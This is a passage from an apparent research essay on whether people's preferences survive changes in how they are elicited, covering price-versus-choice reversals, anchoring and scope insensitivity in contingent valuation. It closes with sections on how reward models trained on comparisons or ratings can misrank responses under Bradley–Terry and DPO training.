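The second experiment used buying prices, which reduced the reversals. Sellers in the first experiment had asked for $3.56 more than the riskier bets were worth on average, while buyers in the second offered about what the bets were worth. An order based on prices can therefore depend on whether people are buying or selling.

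The second experiment also had 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features mattered for each question. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the losses made no such difference to the prices they gave. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher, but the ratio of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose.

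These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people have one attitude to each bet and just don't know how to express it as a number. If that view were right, a feature that makes a bet more attractive should raise both the price people put on the bet and the chance that they choose it.

Some changes to a question leave the order largely unchanged. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge gambles and varied both the type of answer and the mix of gambles. Changing the type of answer, such as from a rating of attractiveness to a price, changed how people ranked the gambles. Changing the mix altered the size of the answers but hardly changed the ranking, as one would expect if the other gambles affected only how people used the response scale.

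### Cases judged alone and side by side

The order can also depend on whether people judge two options separately or together, as it did with the two political candidates. One reason is that some features, such as the number of jobs, are hard to assess without something to compare them to.

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) tested a different explanation for such changes, that people judge a case against others of the same kind. They compare this to the way people call an eagle large and a cabin small without thinking that eagles are bigger than cabins, because they judge each by a different standard. They suspected that people judge punishments the same way, and that a serious fraud can therefore seem to deserve as much punishment as a serious injury until someone compares the two.

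The participants were 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each read about a company's misconduct and chose a punishment, either in dollars or on a scale from 0 to 8. They then read a case from another category, said whether it deserved more or less punishment than the first, and chose a punishment for it. In one pair of cases, a company's childproof safety cap had failed and a child had needed hospital care, while another company had sold repainted cars as new.

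The median award for a physical injury, averaged over three pairs of cases, was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. So a fraud that drew $1.5 million would rank above a typical injury if different juries heard the two cases, but below it if one jury heard the injury case right after the fraud. The researchers found a similar change in what people would pay for public causes, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers or protecting coral reefs.

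The first award may have acted as an anchor. Someone who has awarded $1.5 million for the fraud, and then says the injury deserves more, has to name a larger sum to be consistent. In that case the earlier answer would partly determine the amount, as under imprinting, but not the belief that injuries to people are worse than financial losses.

Sunstein and colleagues expect the order to hold within a category, because people use the same standard whether they judge the cases alone or together. In earlier work, different groups of Texans ranked personal injury cases in almost the same order, which supports the researchers' view that people agree with each other about such cases. The researchers suspect that people agree less when cases come from different categories. They quote Justice Stephen Breyer, who said that if people asked their friends to rank every crime by the punishment it deserved,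 the friends' lists would not match.

They believe most people would trust their broader comparisons more. But they doubt that people have consistent moral intuitions that such comparisons could reveal, so they do not treat the second ranking as the true one.

### Choices that change more than prices

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, by Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, provides evidence against treating choices as a safer measure of preference than numbers. Across 22 studies, the circumstances of a decision generally affected people's choices more than the prices they were willing to pay.

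In the first study, 400 people considered two macarons or three delivered a week later. For some, the two macarons would arrive immediately, and for others they would arrive in 51 weeks. Half of each group chose between the two options, and the other half stated the most they would pay for each.

| Question | Preferred three macarons, delivery now or in 1 week | Preferred three macarons, delivery in 51 or 52 weeks |
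|---|---|---|
| Choice | 43% | 88% |
| Higher price | 76% | 88% |

The change was 45 percentage points for choices and 12 for prices, and the 12 points could be due to chance. A second study, with 200 people and packages of three or six cleaning services, had a similar result. The share choosing the larger package rose from 35% to 81% when both dates were further away, but nearly everyone priced the larger package higher in both cases. Choices also shifted more than prices when the researchers described options as gains or losses, and when they added a third option to make one of the others look better.

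The researchers attribute the steadier prices to the outside standards people think of when asked for a price. They expect these standards to help only if the options differ in something that affects market prices. Shops charge more for three macarons than for two, but the same for blueberry yogurt as for cherry.

This explanation also limits what the steadier prices show. Someone who puts a higher price on three macarons than on two may be reporting how shops price macarons, even if she would rather have two today. It also isn't clearly a mistake to want a treat today and be patient about next year. The change in people's choices might reflect a real difference in what they want, one that mostly didn't show up in their prices.

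Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who assumes that choices directly reveal a fixed order. Most people chose two macarons now over three in a week, but when asked for prices, most put a higher price on the three. Choosing doesn't require people to put a number on a feeling, but choices are more sensitive to the other options shown.

### How many reversals are error

People misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds, so some reversals must be mistakes. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that mistakes can produce more reversals in one direction than the other if people make more errors in one task than in the other. The lopsided results for bets may therefore reflect nothing more than mistakes.

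Suppose everyone prefers the riskier bet, but people make the wrong choice 40% of the time and price the bets in the wrong order 10% of the time. Then 36% of people (0.4 × 0.9) will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, while only 6% (0.6 × 0.1) will do the opposite. This pattern resembles the reversals Lichtenstein and Slovic found, even though everyone in the example has the same stable preference.

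O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore use a less demanding test. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a person who prefers the safer bet should choose it more than half the time and also price it higher more than half the time. With some further assumptions about how preferences vary, the same holds for a group. Under these assumptions, the two percentages can differ when preferences are stable, but both must be on the same side of 50%.

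The researchers applied this test to 323 experiments from earlier papers and 424 from two recent studies. More people favored the safer option when choosing than when valuing in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. But only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second failed the test by more than chance would explain, so by this standard 80% to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences.

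The original 1971 experiment barely fails the test, since 51% of the choices were for the safer bet. Its totals could almost have come from people who preferred the riskier bets and chose nearly at random, but the students' ratings make that unlikely, because people choosing at random should have felt less sure. The students had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer bet, the average was about 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

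In the third experiment, students answered every question three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. Yet he had priced the rejected bet higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the bet he chose. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. The reminders may have made his last answers more consistent, but a slip is a poor explanation for the same reversal three times.

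Stronger tests also find differences that errors do not easily explain. The two recent studies recorded choices and valuations from the same people, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could compare the average preference behind each. They rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 sets of questions. The differences had no consistent direction, however, since people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when valuing in the other half.

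These stronger tests assume that preferences and errors follow a bell curve, but the valuations were somewhat skewed, so the 80% may be too high. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how many reversals are errors. Errors could account for the lopsided totals in most experiments, but this doesn't show that people had one stable order. The researchers also estimate that choices varied about twice as much as valuations, which is another reason not to treat a single choice as more trustworthy than a price.

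### Which orderings hold

People make more errors on some comparisons than on others. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that a comparison is easy when one option is better in every respect and hard when each option is better in some respect. In their phone plan example, it takes little thought to prefer a plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte to one at $10.95 and $4.45, because 5 cents a month is trivial next to a dollar per gigabyte. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to compare with the $10.95 plan. The $32 plan is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month, and many people don't know how much they use.

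Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between products, lotteries and payments at different dates. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

They also found that when people valued bets in chances of winning instead of money, the reversals between choosing and pricing disappeared in the overall totals. They think a risky bet is hard to compare with a sure sum, so people's prices drift toward the middle of the range on offer, which is too high for a small chance at a large prize. If so, people can have stable preferences and still produce reversals. Slovic's explanation also fits the result, because a question about chances should make people attend to the odds, as they already do when choosing. Under either explanation, the order of two bets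 that involve a trade-off depends on the unit people answer in.

The evidence suggests that an ordering is likely to survive a change of question if one item is plainly better than the other and both belong to the same category. It is much less likely to survive if people have to trade one advantage against another, such as a better chance against a larger prize, or if the items come from different categories that people judge by different standards.

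The rule holds only if people agree on what counts as better, which they did for wine ratings but not for the length of a poetry reading. They also need to see both items, or at least judge them under the same conditions. Otherwise, people who see a high anchor can price an average wine above what people who see a low anchor would pay for a better one.

An ordering of items from different categories is also more likely to stay stable when the items differ widely in value. The keyboard and the chocolates have almost nothing in common, but the keyboard's average price was higher in all five groups of students, by about $7 to $35.

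## Whether sensitivity to amount and quality survives a change of question

An ordering shows that ten minutes of an unpleasant noise is worse than two, but not how much worse, which is a matter of sensitivity. In the noise experiments, people asked for more money when the noise was longer. The size of the increase may reflect how much they disliked the extra noise, but each person priced several durations in a row, so it could also come from the series of questions.

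First answers help distinguish these possibilities, because someone naming a first price has no earlier price to adjust. If people have a steady dislike of each extra minute, the first prices of two groups that start with different durations should differ about as much as one person's prices for those durations. If sensitivity mostly comes from adjusting an earlier answer, the groups' first prices should differ much less.

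### First prices and later prices

Experiment 3 allows this comparison because two groups of students priced the same noises in opposite orders.

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price | Longest ÷ shortest | Longest − shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $3.78 (100 seconds) | $5.56 (300 seconds) | $7.15 (600 seconds) | 1.9 | $3.37 |
| Falling | $5.16 (600 seconds) | $3.65 (300 seconds) | $2.01 (100 seconds) | 2.6 | $3.15 |

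The two groups' first prices differ by $1.38, a ratio of 1.4 for a noise six times as long. This difference is too large to be due to chance, so students asked for more to hear a longer noise even before they had an earlier price to adjust. But it is less than half the difference within either group. The two groups' last prices have a ratio of 3.6. A researcher would conclude that duration hardly mattered or that it mattered a great deal, depending on whether they saw only the first prices or only the last.

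Ariely and colleagues had predicted this pattern, since imprinting implies that duration should affect a first price less than it affects later ones.

Students also did not adjust their prices in proportion to the change in duration. Between the 100- and 300-second noises, the average price changed by $1.78 in the rising order and $1.64 in the falling order. Between the 300- and 600-second noises, it changed by slightly less, $1.59 and $1.51, even though the difference in duration was 50% larger. Students may have cared less about each extra second as the noise got longer, or they may have moved their price by a similar amount whenever the next noise was noticeably longer or shorter.

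The students' dollar differences were nearly the same in both orders, but their ratios were not. The wine prices in Experiment 1 had similar ratios in the lowest and highest fifths but very different dollar differences. So neither ratios nor differences are stable in every set of prices.

Even the first prices were not made entirely in isolation. Every student had just considered an anchor price for 300 seconds of noise, which gave them a reason to name a lower price if they began with 100 seconds and a higher one if they began with 600. Without that comparison, the ratio between the first prices might have been smaller than 1.4.

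### An anchor that changed the slope

In Experiment 2, the ratios between a person's prices for different durations were about the same whichever anchor the person had seen. The auction in Experiment 4 used the same three durations, but the ratios differed between the low anchor of 10 cents and the high anchor of $1.

| Anchor | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 ÷ 10 seconds | 60 ÷ 30 seconds | 60 ÷ 10 seconds |
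|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 24¢ | 38¢ | 67¢ | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| $1 | 47¢ | $1.32 | $2.11 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Lengthening the noise from 10 to 60 seconds raised the average bid by 43 cents after the low anchor and by $1.64 after the high one. The difference in ratios comes entirely from the step between 10 and 30 seconds. If the high anchor had only stretched the response scale, the step from 30 to 60 seconds should also have been larger after the high anchor, but it was slightly smaller.

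Experiments 2 and 4 may be less inconsistent than they look. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of each person's own ratios, while those for Experiment 4 are ratios of average bids, which a few high bidders can dominate. The anchors in Experiment 4 were also further apart. Ratios may therefore be stable for most people when anchors are moderate, but Experiment 4 is a good reason not to assume they always are.

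### From one region's lakes to all of Ontario's

Economists have argued about the same problem for decades in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to price things nobody sells, such as clean lakes. If people would pay about the same to save a few lakes as to save hundreds, their answers are a poor guide to how many lakes a government should save. Economists call the amount of the good its scope, and a weak response to it scope insensitivity.

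The best-known example comes from Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch. In the version that Ariely and colleagues give, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, traces the finding to a talk that Kahneman gave in 1984 and published in 1986. Kahneman compared all of Ontario's lakes with those of Muskoka, a small part of the province, and did not report a statistical test. Carson estimates from Kahneman's graph that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes, which is still a small increase for so many more lakes.

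Kahneman and Knetsch's 1992 article also included a telephone survey that resembles Experiment 3. One of the survey's three groups stated what it would pay for a broad set of environmental services, then how much of that total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much to equipment and personnel for rescues. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third with equipment and personnel for rescues.

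| First question | Environmental services | Disaster preparedness | Rescue equipment and personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services (66 people) | $136 | $29 | $14 |
| Disaster preparedness (78 people) | not asked | $152 | $75 |
| Rescue equipment and personnel (74 people) | not asked | not asked | $123 |

The three groups' first answers were close together, averaging $136, $152 and $123, although the researchers meant each good to include the next. But people in the first group would pay only about a tenth as much for rescue equipment as for the whole set. The average amount people would pay for rescue equipment was $14, $75 or $123, depending on which good they were asked about first. A few large answers may have influenced these averages, but the medians also varied widely, from $1 to $25.

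Carson argues that economic theory can explain much of this. People who have already paid for other services have less money left and may need rescue equipment less, so they should value it less than people who consider it alone. He adds that people in the first group had little reason to think environmental services included disaster preparedness. The method also caused some of the difference, because people dividing up a total can't give a part more than the whole.

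These objections are harder to apply to familiar goods like groceries. In a 1998 study that Ariely and colleagues describe, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for small and large quantities of goods such as toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. Some people priced one quantity of each good, and others priced both. Both groups priced the larger quantity higher on average, but the difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both.

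In Experiment 3, the difference within each group was 2.3 to 2.4 times the difference between first prices. The close match between the two studies is partly luck, since their goods and quantities were unrelated, but both show that people value different amounts differently even when each person sees only one, and that seeing several makes the difference much larger.

Frederick and Fischhoff suspected that people respond mostly to where an amount falls within the range they are shown, and little to its absolute size. If so, six rolls of toilet paper would seem like a lot in a survey about two, four and six rolls, but not in one about six, twelve and twenty-four.

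### How often scope tests pass

Defenders of contingent valuation reply that well-designed surveys usually find a response to scope. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which groups asked about different amounts gave values that differed by more than chance would explain, and he found only a handful in which they did not. Nineteen of the studies that found a difference concern goods that people may value without ever using, such as distant wildlife.

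His list includes new analyses of data that critics had collected. In one study, the critics found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect three wilderness areas of different sizes. Their test did not account for which area was larger, and a test that did account for size found a difference. In the same study, people would pay $29 on average to protect one of the areas and $79 to protect all 57 areas, which cover about ten times as much land.

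In the best-known failure of sensitivity to amount, visitors to shopping malls in Atlanta said what they would pay to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, and the median was $25 each time. The survey also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so people who noticed the percentages may have thought the programs were similar. Carson considers the survey too hasty to be trusted, but concedes that it counts as evidence of insensitivity.

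A second study used the same questions but had 87 people think aloud as they answered. Its averages were $84, $62 and $122. Carson shows that without the two largest answers they would have been $54, $62 and $88, rising with the number of birds. But by his estimate of the trend, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds only about doubled what people would pay.

Carson's count is good evidence that people are not generally indifferent to scope, but it is weaker evidence of how often scope matters, because a study could enter the list with one successful comparison even if others failed. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter count for surveys in which each person says yes or no to a single price. It recalculated nine scope tests from published data. Using one common way of estimating average willingness to pay, only four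 passed at the 10% significance level.

Across 52 tests, which also covered topics such as health risks and payment schedules, the share that passed ranged from 35% to 73% depending on which of five standard estimation methods was used. Whitehead and colleagues warn against treating their results as a verdict on contingent valuation, because better statistical models might detect more differences. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below one price, so a small survey can easily miss a real response to scope.

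Asking each person several questions can solve this problem. Whitehead and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which single questions failed to detect a response to scope but a sequence of questions succeeded. They credit the extra precision of having more answers. But a person who answers several questions can also compare the amounts, as the students in Experiment 3 did. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether more answers made an existing response easier to detect or the comparisons made the response larger.

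Critics tend to leave out tests that ask each person about several options, because people may simply make their answers consistent. In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024), a defender objects that this excludes much of the evidence, since many modern surveys use that design. Carson gives an example in which people did more than make their answers consistent. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people valued the first two rises in the water level highly but valued a third much less, because it would topple many of the rock towers the lake is famous for. If they had merely assumed that more water must be worth more, they would have valued the third rise highly too.

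The Mono Lake results show that people can respond sensibly to a series of questions, but they don't show that people would give the same values if asked about only one water level. Both sides in this dispute have also had a stake in the answer. Exxon and BP paid for much of the critical research after their oil spills, and Whitehead worked for the state of Florida in its case against BP.

### When the prices on the page change

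Choice experiments are surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several features, including cost. A researcher might offer two plans for new wetlands that differ in size, distance from home and the tax needed to pay for them. A simple model of the choices gives each option a score:

score = b₁ × size + b₂ × wildlife − m × cost

Here b₁ and b₂ are the weights people give to size and wildlife, and m is the weight they give to each dollar. WTP for one more unit of size is b₁ ÷ m. If b₁ is 6, b₂ is 3 and m is 0.1, an extra unit of size is worth $60 and an extra unit of wildlife $30. If larger costs in the survey make each dollar seem less important, so that m falls to 0.05, the two values double to $120 and $60, but an extra unit of size is still worth twice as much as an extra unit of wildlife.

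The prices in a survey seem to affect the answers. Whitehead describes an analysis of an earlier choice experiment with 44 versions; the analysis appeared in a 2017 book funded by BP. Four of the versions were identical except for their costs, and estimated willingness to pay was higher in those with higher costs.

He objects that the critics used only a small part of the data and ignored that each person had answered several questions. He also points out that the original researchers had designed the full set of versions to cover the whole range of values. This last objection is the most serious. People who see only high costs reveal little about how they would respond to low ones, so the model has to extrapolate, and different cost ranges could lead to different estimates even if people's values were the same. Ignoring repeated answers would mainly make the result look more certain than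 it is. The finding is therefore suggestive, and it comes from only four versions of one survey.

The higher estimates may also come from people who ignore the cost. In one of his own surveys, Whitehead estimated a 36% probability that a respondent ignored it, and allowing for this halved the WTP estimate. If 30% of people say yes at any price, they alone add at least $30 to the average when the highest price in the survey is $100, and at least $60 when it is $200. Raising the prices would then raise the estimate without changing how anyone valued a dollar.

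The range of options shown can also matter for features other than price. In *Testing the fundamental assumption of choice experiments*, Luisetti, Bateman and Turner (2011) tested whether people judge the features of an option in absolute or relative terms. They asked people about possible new wetlands and showed them one of two ranges of distances. The effect of distance on value was not consistent across the two ranges, as it should have been if people judged distance in absolute terms. The researchers suggest that people may have judged each distance against the others on offer. The test relied on differences in where people lived, so other differences between the residents may have contributed.

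Whitehead reports that WTP rose with the costs, but not whether people kept the same trade-offs between size and wildlife when the weight they gave to money changed. The closest test is Experiment 3, where the anchor changed the price students put on the noise but had no detectable effect on how they ranked it among other annoyances. This is some support for stable trade-offs, though the ranking was too coarse to reveal a small change.

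Stronger evidence shows that trade-offs without money can change when the question is directly about them. In Experiment 6, an anchor in minutes of noise changed how much noise people would endure to avoid a foul drink. Baron likewise warns in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that the trade-off people make between two features sometimes depends on the range of each feature they have seen. As the simple model implies, a change in the value of money need not affect other trade-offs, but this doesn't mean those trade-offs are fixed.

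### Direction, rough ratio and exact slope

Economists often express sensitivity as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in value for each 1% change in amount. For two amounts, it is

elasticity = log(value of larger ÷ value of smaller) / log(larger amount ÷ smaller amount)

An elasticity of 0 means the amount makes no difference to the value, and an elasticity of 1 means doubling the amount doubles the value. At 0.5, doubling the amount raises the value by about 41%. In Experiment 3, the elasticity was 0.17 between the first prices, 0.36 within the rising order and 0.53 within the falling order.

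Burrows, Newman and colleagues, in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as possible minimums for an adequate response to scope, but Whitehead sees no objective basis for either. These thresholds are meant for environmental surveys, but Experiment 3 illustrates the difficulty with them. Students from the same university priced the same noises, yet the first prices would fail both thresholds, the rising prices would pass only the 0.2 threshold, and the falling prices would pass both.

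A low elasticity can also be reasonable. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 explanations for a weak response to scope, one of which is that people may care little about further amounts once they have enough. In one study it cites, on giant panda reserves, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for another hectare once the reserve reached 200. In Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey, different people considered oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. People would pay an average of 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, and this was the only pair of sizes that differed by more than chance would explain. The response to spill size became clearer when the analysis allowed for people's doubts about whether the program would work.

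This makes it hard to say how large the response should be. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies in which they could judge the size of the response, and they considered it too small in all three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who had conducted one of those studies, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread it. Carson maintains that a scope test can establish the direction of a difference but not how large it should be.

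The direction in which amount and quality affect people's valuations usually survives a change of question when people agree on whether more is better or worse and believe they will get what the survey describes. It held for noises and groceries even in comparisons between people who had each named only one price, and it held in most of the studies Carson reviewed. It can fail when people doubt the offer. In a survey about preserving horse farms in Kentucky, people valued saving all of them less than saving 75%, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all.

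A rough ratio between prices also survives, but only as a wide range. Across the noise experiments, making the noise six times as long multiplied the average price people asked for by 1.4 to 4.5 when comparing first prices or prices within a group. It would be reasonable to call a ratio of 10 wrong for these noises, but not to prefer a ratio of 1.9 to one of 2.6, because the order of the questions could produce either.

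The exact slope changes with the question. The price of an extra 50 seconds in the auction was almost four times as high after one anchor as after the other. The extra amount that students would pay for the better wine also varied, from about $3 to almost $10, depending on their digits. A figure such as 40 cents per extra minute describes how people answered one set of questions in one order, and another set could produce a very different figure.

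## What a reward model trained on comparisons could get wrong

When the question changes, some features of a valuation stay the same, such as people asking for more money to hear a longer noise, while others change, such as the exact price of an extra minute. This suggests that a reward model should be judged against the statements about people's preferences that are true under every reasonable elicitation. These usually amount to a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of things and leaves others unranked, plus whether certain features raise or lower a valuation. A reward model misses when it contradicts one of these statements, so it cannot miss where reasonable elicitations disagree.

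### Orderings that hold however people are asked

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a policy makes people better off but those people's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed relying only on the choices that do not conflict. By their definition, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances include when she chooses, how the options are presented, and any anchor she has seen.

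The definition has to distinguish the options from the circumstances of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel do this by imagining that someone else will choose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so color belongs to the option. A random number the person considered beforehand belongs only to her own act of choosing, so it should not count. The test suits reward models, which score responses on people's behalf.

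Bernheim and Rangel apply the definition to coherent arbitrariness. In their model, an anchor changes how much weight a person gives to one good relative to another, within limits, and her choices are consistent for any given anchor. For example, a minute of noise might be as bad for her as losing anywhere from 20 to 40 cents, depending on the anchor. One option ranks above another only if it is better at both limits.

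| Offer A | Offer B | Advantage of A at 20¢ a minute | Advantage of A at 40¢ a minute | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for 10 minutes | $4 for 10 minutes | $1.00 | $1.00 | A |
| $5 for 10 minutes | $2 for 5 minutes | $2.00 | $1.00 | A |
| $3 for 10 minutes | $1.50 for 5 minutes | $0.50 | −$0.50 | None |

Although the $5 and $2 offers involve a trade-off between money and comfort, their order is part of the target because the extra $3 is enough to make up for the lost comfort at either limit. The target doesn't include the order of the $3 and $1.50 offers. As the limits move closer together, more comparisons become unambiguous, until the person has an ordinary complete ranking.

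Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous choices never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Any finite set of responses can therefore be given scores that agree with the whole target, so a model never has to get one statement wrong to get another right. The proof assumes that people also choose from sets of more than two options. If they only compare pairs, cycles remain possible.

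Real labelers make mistakes, so "never" is too strict. A more tolerant rule would rank B above A if most choices favor B under each reasonable elicitation, taken separately. Pooling choices across elicitations would be worse, because the result would depend on how often each elicitation was used. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar objection to following whatever a person chooses most often. They add that people may best understand the options when they are presented in a way that is rarely used.

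In Bernheim and Rangel's model of anchoring, unambiguous choice amounts to treating each anchor as a separate self and ranking B above A only if every self agrees. A reward model usually learns from many people, and the same rule can require agreement among them too, which leaves fewer rankings that the model could get wrong.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) takes pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known and measures how often a model ranks it higher. This gives a way to count misses without knowing the correct score for any response. To count only misses, a tester would use pairs whose order stayed the same across several elicitations.

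### A level that training neither learns nor uses

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons contain no information about the scores' overall level. Adding a number c(prompt), which depends on the prompt but not on the response, to the scores of all responses to that prompt changes no predicted choice. The number could be 5 for a question about cooking and −300 for one about taxes.

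This would be a problem if the next stage of training used the level, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that its ideal result does not depend on it. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best balance between reward and penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(prompt) to every score multiplies each exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(prompt)/β), so the constant cancels.

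Suppose the starting model gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time.

| Score of A | Score of B | β | Probability of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 65% |
| 101 | 103 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 65% |

Adding 100 to both scores makes no difference. So if an anchor raised a labeler's valuations of all the responses to a prompt by the same amount, it would affect neither the labeler's comparisons nor the trained language model. Real training only approximates this ideal result, but developers already treat the overall level of the scores as arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt, to reduce their variance.

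*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) states the general principle that many reward functions can fit the same data, even with unlimited data, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use.

### A scale that works like the drift penalty

The scale of the scores affects how far training moves the language model toward responses that score well. In the example, doubling both scores raises the probability of B from 65% to 93%, just as halving β would. Doubling β as well brings it back to 65%. Changing the scale can't reverse the order of two scores, so it can't cause a miss by itself.

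In a Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the rewards comes from how consistently people choose. If tired labelers chose B 73% of the time instead of 88%, the fitted gap would fall from about 2 points to about 1, which has the same effect as doubling β. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of the options, while unlimited comparisons with errors of exactly the Bradley–Terry type would also reveal the size of the differences. They warn that the second result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors.

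Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, relax the assumption about errors by letting the model learn how much judgments of each response vary. Doubling every score and every standard deviation then changes no predicted choice, so comparisons no longer determine the scale either. They recover both the level and the scale by adding two labels to some responses, one for whether the quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a high threshold. They call these labels anchors, though they are not irrelevant numbers like those in anchoring experiments. The labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, with thresholds at chosen percentiles of the scores, so the level they recovered was partly a convention rather than a measurement of what people want.

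The reward scale is least informative when people agree completely. If every labeler picks B over A, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their rewards grows, so the final gap depends on the training settings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that people might nearly always choose a response without a spelling error over one with it, and might be just as consistent in choosing a response without dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would then treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, too few to show how often people would choose B.

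A developer can change β to correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but no single β can correct one that is too large for some prompts and too small for others. This matters because improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a training run, and 27% ended with a worse fit to the labels than at the start. They prove that no method using only comparisons within prompts can always find the language model its developer would prefer. In their example, one model fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another improves two other answers by 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, though the first is far better overall.

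### Pooled ratings that reverse a shared preference

Arbitrary scales can do more damage when developers collect ratings instead of comparisons. Suppose two raters both value response B one and a half times as much as response A, but they use different scales. One rates A 20 and B 30, while the other rates A 60 and B 90.

| Ratings | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Low rater | 20 | 30 |
| High rater | 60 | 90 |
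| Average if both rate both responses | 40 | 60 |
| High rater scores only A, low rater scores only B | 60 | 30 |

A model fitted to the two ratings in the last row would rank A first, which is wrong because both raters put B above A whatever numbers they use.

Collecting more ratings helps only if each response gets a similar mix of raters. If the low rater gives all of B's ratings, A has the higher average once the high rater gives more than a quarter of A's. If each response gets one rating, from a rater chosen by coin toss, the order is wrong a quarter of the time. With many randomly assigned ratings, the averages end up in the right order, though their size still depends on the raters. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) proves that when people have personal rating scales, a plain average need not approach an item's true quality score, even as the number of ratings grows.

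Raters use scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and that each annotator's share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs.

One remedy is to estimate each rater's scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this with a multiplier and an offset that convert a reward model's score into a particular rater's numbers. This improves predictions of ratings, but Raj proves that it cannot change which of two responses ranks higher if every multiplier is positive. It therefore could not correct a model that had already learned to put A first. Raj's reward model avoids this fault because it learned from comparisons.

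A reward model trained on comparisons can get a preference wrong even when the raters share it, if they compare different pairs. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, A. Both prefer B to A, and the data would show this if both compared A with B directly. But if the first compares only A with C and the second compares only B with C, the data show A beating C and C beating B. The fitted scores then put A first and B last.

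A result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) implies a condition under which comparisons are safe. The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. An anchor would also count. The paper proves that with unlimited data, and with every pair equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others.

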